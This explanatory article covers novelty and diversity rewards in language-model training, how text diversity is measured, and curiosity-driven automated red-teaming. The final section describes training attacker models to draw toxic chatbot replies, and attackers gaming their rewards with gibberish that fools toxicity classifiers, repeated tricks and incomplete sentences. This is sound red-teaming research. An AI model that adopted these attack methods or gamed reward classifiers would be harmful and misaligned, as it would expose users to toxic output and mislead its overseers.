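# Novelty and diversity rewards in language-model training and their degenerate outputs

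## What are novelty and diversity rewards, and why add them to language-model training?

Novelty and diversity rewards are terms that researchers add to a language model's training to give varied text a higher score. A diversity reward is higher when an answer differs from the model's other answers to the same prompt, and a novelty reward is higher when it differs from what the model produced earlier in training. Ordinary training tends to make a model repeat itself, which is a problem for someone who wants fifty story ideas or a wide set of attacks to test a chatbot against, though it matters little for a question with one short answer. But a program has to measure the difference, and two texts can differ in ways that no reader would care about.

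### Policies, groups and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat the model as the policy, the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the situation, and the next token as the action.

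Users can adjust the randomness of sampling without any training by changing a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. A token that is a hundred times as likely as another at temperature 1 is ten times as likely at temperature 2.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In training on human preferences, the reward usually applies to the whole answer rather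 than to each token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Much of the work on diversity rewards builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper) and grades each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

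Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

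Most recipes add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy $\pi$ away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. The whole objective is then to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities have come apart and $\beta$ sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that strays too far can find text that scores well and reads badly.

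### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats and nearly every sample is the same token, as all samples would be at zero entropy.

The KL penalty already gives entropy some protection. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that the negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus a term that favors outputs likely under the reference model. The penalty therefore acts as an entropy bonus while also pulling the policy toward the reference model. The paper proves that the best policy under such a penalty gives every action a nonzero probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This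 guarantee is weak, because an answer's probability can be above zero and still be too small for the answer to appear in practice.

### Why maximizing reward narrows the output

Suppose a prompt has twenty equally good answers. A policy that always writes the same one gets the same expected reward as a policy that samples from all twenty, so expected reward provides no incentive to keep producing the other nineteen.

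Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training also pushes actively toward the single answer. They study a stripped-down learner that picks among finished answers, and derive how the ratio between the probabilities of answers $i$ and $j$ changes over time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

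Here $a$ is the advantage, which is the reward minus the current average. Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because a more probable answer is sampled more often and so gets more updates. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though they are equally good.

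The paper calls the collapse inevitable, which seems too strong when correct answers earn exactly the same reward. As the wrong answer becomes rarer, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages of the correct answers shrink, and the drift slows. If all answers earn the same reward from the start, the equation gives no drift.

A KL penalty changes where training ends up but does not restore variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known optimum of the penalized objective, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so a correct but rare method stays rare. Unequal rewards are worse for variety, because the odds between two answers grow exponentially with the gap in their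 rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12. With $\beta$ at 0.001, it multiplies them by $e^{100}$, which leaves practically one answer. The earlier paper describes how training proceeds without a penalty, and this one describes where it ends with one. Neither objective rewards variety among good answers.

Rewards based on human judgments also tend to favor familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct in a public preference dataset. The answer that was more probable under a base model (one trained only to predict text) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They write the reward as true usefulness plus a weight $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the text under the base model, so an $\alpha$ of zero would mean no such bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at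 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

At the same optimum, the trained policy raises the base model's probabilities for equally useful answers to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If that power is 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Training therefore favors more typical answers over equally useful alternatives, even with a perfectly fitted reward model.

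### How alike are the answers of deployed models?

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

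In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of those also scored above 0.8. The same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

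They also re-examined its main example, a request for a metaphor about time, where Jiang and colleagues had found two groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. In 750 fresh responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. In responses from the original study, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers look less like two clusters than the first paper suggested, but they are hardly more varied. Nobody has properly measured how often people would also choose the river, which is a very old metaphor.

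Language models also repeat character names in fiction. Zhang and colleagues print three stories by one model that all begin with a woman named Elara vanishing without a goodbye. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced another stock character, Elias and his lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to refine one open model.

The training stage at which diversity disappears seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the Tülu 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came before any preference data was used, so typicality bias among raters cannot be the whole explanation. Other work, cited in *Character-Name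 Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training removed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage differs between model families and that collapse is not guaranteed, since some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the human text they should match.

Raising the sampling temperature, the obvious way to make outputs more varied, often fails. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts the favorite led by over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one, and doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about a thousand to one. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that sameness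 persisted at high temperatures, and they attributed it partly to the fixed templates that mark turns in a chat.

Changing the prompt works better. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the trained model must still contain a good deal of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised embedding diversity by rewording requests. But when they had a model label the idea in each metaphor, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, a change they could not distinguish from chance.

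If prompts can recover variety this easily, changing the training needs a justification. Jiang and colleagues argue that users should not have to ask for variety, to which Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can reword prompts without involving users. The stronger reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. GRPO has little to compare when the answers in a group are nearly identical, and a solution that never appears is never rewarded. People who build reasoning models therefore worry about entropy collapse, the fall of entropy toward zero during training.

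### Three ways to pay for variety

An entropy bonus pays for randomness at each token. With $s$ for the prompt and text so far, and $\lambda$ for the size of the bonus, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

The bonus depends only on probabilities. It is the same whether the model is undecided between two proof strategies or between "thus" and "hence".

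A diversity reward compares finished answers within a group. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) samples six answers to a prompt and pays each one for its distance from its nearest neighbor:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i \cdot e_j}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. The distance is 0 for answers with the same embedding and 1 for opposite ones. Taking the nearest neighbor, and not the average, prevents a single outlier from making five copies look varied. With this reward and a test of quality alongside it, 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 distinct shades, against 18 from the model before training. Sinha and colleagues use a simpler relative of the idea and divide each reward by how often its answer occurs in the group.

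A novelty reward compares an answer $y$ with a memory $M$ of earlier outputs. In its simplest form it reuses the same distance:

$$n(y) = \min_{m \in M} \frac{1 - e_y \cdot e_m}{2}$$

Over a long training run, a model can keep earning a diversity reward by giving the same six different answers at every step. Under a novelty reward, those answers stop earning reward once they are in the memory, so the model has to keep producing new ones even after it has run out of good answers.

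GRPO can magnify a small diversity bonus, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and earn bonuses of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the first were correct and the other three wrong. Once a model gets a prompt right every time, even a tiny bonus can determine the whole update for that prompt.

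### An older version of the problem

Researchers have rewarded novelty in game-playing agents for much longer than in language models. In many games, points are so rare that an agent acting at random never finds any, so designers added a curiosity bonus, often equal to the agent's error in predicting what it would see next. Unfamiliar rooms produced large errors, so the agent explored them. Random noise also produces large errors, and learning doesn't reduce them. In 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Changing the channel kept earning the agent a bonus, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

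### Surface and substance

The noisy-television problem also occurs in text. A model asked for a shade of blue can reply "azure", "One lovely shade is azure" or, in French, "azur". These strings have different embeddings but name the same shade. Differences in wording, language, length or padding that don't change the content are surface variety. Substantive variety is what a user would count as different, such as another shade, another method of proof or another kind of failure in the system under test. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that a model can satisfy a diversity-only objective with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers, which are all easier to find than a new idea. Each of these rewards therefore raises the questions of which kind of variety a model produces to earn it and what must accompany the reward to make that variety substantive.

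## How is variety in text measured, and what does each measure miss?

A diversity measure reduces a set of answers to one number, using a rule for when two answers count as the same. Some common rules compare words, some compare embeddings, and a few test whether a person would gain anything from the second answer. Even within one family, definitions vary between papers. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 measures that use embeddings and found that "remote-clique" meant the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another.

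### Counting word sequences

The simplest measures compare wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score based on how many of a sentence's n-grams, usually up to four words long, also occur in a reference sentence. Self-BLEU uses the model's other answers as the references, so a high score means repetition.

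Suppose someone asks two models what to give a friend who gardens. One replies "Give her some sturdy gardening gloves", "Tough gloves would suit any gardener" and "Protect those hands with thick mitts". The other replies "You could give her a trowel", "You could give her a book" and "You could give her a rosebush".

| Measure | Three paraphrases | Three ideas, one template |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (single words) | 17/18 = 0.94 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
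| Distinct-2 (word pairs) | 15/15 = 1.00 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Different presents | 1 | 3 |

The paraphrases rate as more diverse on every n-gram measure because the only word they share is "gloves". Each sentence in the other set shares five of its six words with its neighbors, along with most of its longer word sequences. A model rewarded for these scores would therefore get a higher reward by rewording one idea than by finding two more, yet some work on automated red-teaming uses Self-BLEU as a reward.

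N-gram scores also tend to cluster near their maximum. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, sampled stories from many versions of open models. Every version scored between 96% and 99.5% on their lexical measure, a length-adjusted form of distinct-4, although average story quality ranged from 17% to 92% of full marks.

A high n-gram diversity score can therefore hide a large loss of content. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of different answers in ten samples, as counted by a trained classifier, fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while distinct-4, an n-gram measure, fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of different answers fell from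 2.95 to 2.31 while distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. N-gram counts take little compute and catch verbatim copying, but they are a poor measure of how many different ideas a model's outputs contain.

### Average distance between embeddings

An embedding model should place "gloves" and "mitts" close together, which avoids the mistake in the gardening example. Su and colleagues report that the most widely used embedding measure is mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two answers, averaged over all pairs.

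The average distance can also be higher for a group with only two different answers than for a group with four. Suppose four answers have embeddings of length 1, two pointing in one direction and two in the opposite direction. Two of the six pairs are identical, with a distance of 0, and the other four pairs have a cosine of −1 and a distance of 2, so the mean is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the four embeddings are instead at right angles to one another, every distance is 1 and so is the mean.

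The reason is that mean pairwise distance depends only on the sum of the vectors. For $n$ answers with embeddings $e_i$ of length 1, it equals

$$D = \frac{n^2 - \lVert \sum_i e_i \rVert^2}{n(n-1)}$$

The opposed pairs cancel out, so their sum has length 0 and they get the highest score four answers can have. Any other group that cancels out gets the same score, whether it contains two different answers or four.

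The nearest-neighbor distance in *Forty Shades of Blue* doesn't have this problem, since every answer in the opposed pairs has an exact copy and scores 0. But if two samples in a group contain the same new idea, neither is rewarded for it, however different they are from the rest.

### Determinants and the Vendi score

Other measures look at the whole group at once. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced a training method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) that uses a determinant. They build a matrix $L$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the similarity $e_i \cdot e_j$. For two answers with cosine $c$,

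$$\det(L) = 1 - c^2$$

which is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. With more answers it is a squared volume. A copy adds no new direction, so it flattens the shape and the volume is 0. The two opposed pairs therefore have a determinant of 0, and the four answers at right angles have a determinant of 1.

Three different answers and one copy score 0, the same as four copies. DQO rewards the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as answers become more alike. If four answers all have cosines of 0.95 with one another, the determinant is about 0.0005 and its logarithm is −7.6. With one exact copy, the logarithm is minus infinity, which no training run can use. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$ and use $\det(L + I)$, whose logarithm for $k$ answers always lies between 0 and $k$. With this change, the answers at right angles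 score 16, but the opposed pairs and four identical answers both score 5.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their measure from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can be expressed as an effective number of species. If ten species are equally common, the effective number is ten. If one of them accounts for nearly every tree, it is close to one. The Vendi score applies the same idea to a similarity matrix $K$, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which describe how the group is spread over independent directions:

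$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Four unrelated answers score 4, and four identical answers score 1. The table compares the measures on five groups of four answers. Similarity is always the dot product of the answers' embeddings.

| Group of four answers | Mean pairwise distance | $\det(L)$ | $\det(L+I)$ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
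| Two opposed pairs of copies | 1.33 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Two pairs of copies at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| One pair of copies and two others, all at right angles | 0.83 | 0 | 12 | 2.83 |
| Four answers at right angles | 1.00 | 1 | 16 | 4 |

The Vendi score is the easiest to interpret, but it also wrongly counts the opposed pairs as one answer, because opposite vectors lie on the same line. This rarely matters with real text, because even answers to unrelated requests usually have a slightly positive cosine similarity.

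A more common problem comes from the embeddings. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, and the score is only as good as that choice. If an embedding model places four different ideas close together, with cosines of 0.8 between every pair, their Vendi score is only 1.8. Surface variety, such as a translation of the same text, can raise the score. The score also doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a measure that does.

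The choice of measure affects how large an improvement looks. On the four diversity benchmarks in *Forty Shades of Blue*, the trained model scored 155.5% higher than its starting point on embedding distance and 94.0% higher on a Vendi-type score, though neither figure measures the increase in the number of ideas.

### A test with cities

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the different answers are easy to count. They trained models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then took 100 samples from each at temperature 1. The rewards were quality alone for one model, quality plus mean pairwise distance for another, and quality plus the determinant for a third.

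| Training reward | Cities recommended | Number of cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 11 | 4.6 |

With mean pairwise distance, two cities made up 85 of the 100 samples, as the example with opposed pairs would suggest. The determinant produced eleven cities, but Budapest came up 45 times and seven of the others only once each. The last column applies the ecologists' formula to the city counts, which shrinks the determinant's lead from eleven cities against four to 4.6 against 3.0. The experiment used a single prompt, so it illustrates the clustering problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

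Su and colleagues take three terms from earlier work on diversity in ecology and economics, and two of them describe the difference between the last two columns. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The count of eleven cities measures variety, and Budapest's 45% reflects balance. A list of eleven Hungarian towns could match both figures and still have little disparity.

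They tested the 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, some simulated points and some Wikipedia text, changing one of the three components at a time and checking whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three components. Graph Entropy, which summarizes a graph built over the embeddings, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. These results are a good reason to avoid using mean pairwise distance by default. But a training step compares perhaps four to eight answers, and a measure that ranks large collections well may be unreliable on a group that small.

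### Would a user want both answers?

A more direct approach is to ask people whether two answers differ and train a classifier to imitate their judgments. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

The authors labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To count the different answers in a sample, a program goes through them in order and compares each with a random member of every class found so far. The answer joins the first class that the classifier says it matches, or else starts a new one. The number of classes after $k$ answers is the score, distinct$_k$. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with n-grams.)

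One measure of variety counts the different answers a model gives to the same prompt. In a test of 2024 models with 1,100 prompts and ten samples for each, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the least capable of the three, had the highest score, 6.74. The count mainly misses quality, and bad answers can raise it because they usually differ from good ones and from each other.

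The benchmark therefore has a second score that includes quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. Later answers are less likely to be seen, so the score is a weighted average in which each answer counts for a fifth less than the one before:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is a quality rating from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeated one. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2. Llama 3.2 1B scores 2.81, GPT-4o scores 3.27, and Gemma 2 2B has the highest score at 4.63.

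The classifier's accuracy limits how reliable these scores are. The paper reports 79% accuracy in the main text and 71% in an appendix, and with 100 test pairs either figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Errors on single pairs also add up when the program sorts ten answers. If the classifier were wrong on a random fifth of pairs, ten paraphrases of one answer would count as about 2.0 different answers, and ten different answers as about 5.5. Real errors aren't random, but the calculation suggests that the scores are better read as a ranking than as a literal count. The classifier still agreed with people better than BLEU, ROUGE (a similar word-overlap score) or BERTScore (which compares embeddings word by word).

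The definition also assumes that a user wants alternatives. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the best car to buy, who may prefer to get the same advice every time.

Li and colleagues turned this kind of classifier into a training reward. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that the classifier classifies as different from it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun about bugs, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. The original classifier could process only 512 tokens, so they used the same human labels to train a new one with a longer limit.

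Li and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.49 on the NoveltyBench count, compared with 2.08 for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the reward and the test both used classifiers trained on the same labels, so a quirk shared by the classifiers could raise the score without giving users more choice. For mathematics, a language model wrote the labels, and the classifier matched them on 89% of 200 test examples. That figure measures agreement with the language model rather than with people.

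### Running the programs

With computer code, researchers can measure variety without judging meaning. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each prompt describes the input, for example a list of tuples of four numbers, and lets the model decide what the function does with it. They sampled 32 programs per task and ran each one on a set of test inputs. Two programs count as the same if their outputs match on every input, and programs that crash or return nothing are excluded. The score is the number of distinct working programs divided by 32.

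Counting only working programs with different outputs ignores variable names, comments and layout. Models trained on human preferences are commonly found to be less varied than their base models, and an embedding measure for code makes them look much less varied, but they come out ahead on this count. Their working programs repeat each other more, but so many more of their programs work that the total is higher.

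Comparing outputs treats two programs that sort a list by completely different algorithms as the same, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants new ways to solve a problem. It treats two programs as different if they differ only in adding 1 to the result. It also compares the data type of each output, so returning the same numbers as a list or as a tuple counts as a difference. Programs that differ only on some rare input look identical if no test covers it, but the paper reasonably accepts this error because it can only lower a model's score.

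### Language models as judges

Stories can't be run the way code can, so Shypula and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to rate how far two stories overlap in concept and theme. On these ratings alone, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% for diversity, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 24.2%. But the base model's stories earned only 32% of full marks for quality, compared with 91% for the trained model's, so the diversity ratings were apparently counting incoherence as variety.

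The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the difference between two stories $a$ and $b$ by the quality $V$ of each:

$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1 - \text{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

The order then reversed, with the base model scoring 9.9% and the trained one 17.8%. Because quality enters the score twice, a model with 2.8 times the quality gets about eight times the credit for the same amount of difference. That choice is defensible, but it makes the corrected score largely a measure of quality. The reversal also doesn't hold for every trained model, since Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored only 6.0%.

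Judges can also give credit for surface variety. Chen and colleagues print explanations in which GPT-4o mini gives DQO a higher diversity score than ordinary training, in one case partly for "markdown-like formatting" and in another for different ways of introducing the steps of a calculation. In a test on code, Shypula and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge's ratings mostly followed the sampling temperature.

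### How well do the measures agree with people?

In the most careful comparison, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then to choose one of those replies and rephrase it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the rephrased replies included "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Each of three tasks had 200 sets, half with varied content and half with paraphrases, and a separate group of workers gave every set ten ratings. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the kind of set. Because the two kinds are equally common, a measure that gives no tied scores can reach a correlation of at most about 0.87.

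| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than n-grams, and on replies to comments they came close to the human raters. Newer embedding models may have narrowed the gap further. The paper also measured how well each score tracked sampling temperature, and here distinct-n scored higher than the human raters, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes a text's form, not its content. If so, the fact that a measure rises with temperature doesn't show that the measure can detect new ideas.

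Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor replies, so the researchers had to tell them to ignore quality. Participants also struggled with sets of more than ten replies. In the main study, raters did poorly when asked to judge variety of form separately from variety of content.

Newer training papers often check their measures against people on a much smaller scale. To support its use of GPT-4o mini as a judge, the DQO paper compared the model's preferences with human ones on 18 prompts, with four answers from each of two models. On 16 of the 18, both the judge and the people rated DQO's answers as more varied. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores "highly correlated", but the published scores have a correlation of only about 0.41, which with 18 prompts could be due to chance. The two sets of scores agree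 on which model is more varied overall, but they don't clearly agree on which prompts show the larger difference. A diversity reward has to make even finer distinctions, between single answers to the same prompt.

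## What did curiosity-driven red-teaming produce?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before anyone else does. For a chatbot, testers write prompts that might draw an insulting or dangerous reply, and developers then train the chatbot to handle those prompts safely. Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write the prompts. Variety matters because fifty rewordings of one successful prompt reveal only one fault.

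### Why an attacker repeats itself

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built the loop that most later work has kept. An attacker model writes a question, a target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. The attacker's reward rises with that probability.

The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before any reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the attacker's 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply. After training with a weak KL penalty, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one kind of question that worked, and it got no extra reward for finding another. With a stronger KL penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

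### The curiosity objective, term by term

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the curiosity bonus from game-playing agents. Their attacker was the smallest GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model that was already five years old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The reward design has lasted longer. The attacker receives an instruction $z$ and writes a prompt $x$, the target replies with $y$, and training maximizes

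$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\cos}(x)\big]$$

$R(y)$ is the classifier's estimate that the reply is toxic. The reference model in the KL penalty is the original GPT-2. The third term is the entropy bonus, because the average of $-\log \pi(x \mid z)$ over many samples is the entropy.

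The last two terms are novelty rewards, and their memory $M$ holds every prompt from earlier in the run. $B_{\text{BLEU}}$ is the negative of the Self-BLEU score and so rewards new wording. $B_{\cos}$ does the same for meaning, using embeddings:

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \cos(e_x, e_m)$$

(The paper prints a sum without the $1/|M|$, but it also describes the term as bounded, which fits only an average.)

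The weights were 0.001 for the KL penalty, 0.01 for the entropy bonus and 1 for each novelty reward. These settings leave the reference model with very little influence. If the novelty terms stay fixed for a moment, the best policy gives each prompt a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/11}\exp\big((R + B)/0.011\big)$$

where $B$ is the total novelty reward. A garbled prompt that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model is only about 3.5 times less likely under this policy. An extra 0.1 of toxicity or novelty multiplies a prompt's probability by almost 9,000.

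### The gibberish penalty

For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues added another term, $G(x) = -P(x \text{ is gibberish})$. The probability comes from a public classifier that recognizes random letters, word salad and milder grammatical nonsense. They said they added the term so that test prompts would look like something a person would type. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that publicized the work, gave another reason, which is that random text can cause the toxicity classifier to assign a falsely high score.

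Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *Stable-GFlowNet* that toxicity classifiers may erroneously give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, more or less at random. If a well-defended target answers every sensible prompt politely, 0.2 is the highest score available. Gibberish also easily earns a novelty reward, because two random strings share almost no word sequences.

Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to satisfy, and most of the attacker's text after training was not gibberish. Some loopholes remained. For example, the attacker sometimes sent Dolly, an early open chatbot, incomplete sentences, which Dolly continued as if they were its own text.

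### Results and ablations

In the first experiment, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, then a GPT-2 target continued the text. The curiosity method elicited about as many toxic continuations as plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. Against two instruction-following targets, it also elicited more toxic replies.

The gap between the curiosity method and the others was largest with Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as targets. Out of 120,000 prompts, the curiosity method produced about 50,000 unique ones whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the other methods produced about 500. But two prompts count as unique even if they differ only by a comma. Plain reinforcement learning also varied widely between runs, producing 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 unique prompts in four runs against GPT-3.5.

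One rival method rewarded variety in the target's replies instead of in the prompts. Its attacker repeatedly sent Dolly nearly the same prompt. Dolly samples its replies at random, so one prompt can produce many different replies, much as one button on the noisy television kept producing new pictures.

The ablations, which add or change one part at a time, used the film-review task:

- The entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity and the share of toxic replies, but left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged. At a weight of 1 instead of 0.01, it made the prompts much less effective.
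- Training plain reinforcement learning at temperature 2.0 increased variety, but it still fell well short of the novelty rewards at temperature 0.7.
- A stronger KL penalty made prompts more varied and less effective, and no setting matched the curiosity method on both.
- The Self-BLEU reward improved both diversity measures, and all three terms together gave the most variety.

These results support the paper's main claim that remembering past outputs increases variety more than randomness does. They are weaker evidence that the outputs varied in substance. Self-BLEU and embedding similarity served both as rewards and as tests of diversity, and this task had no gibberish penalty, so some of the added diversity may have been incoherent text.

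### The 196 prompts

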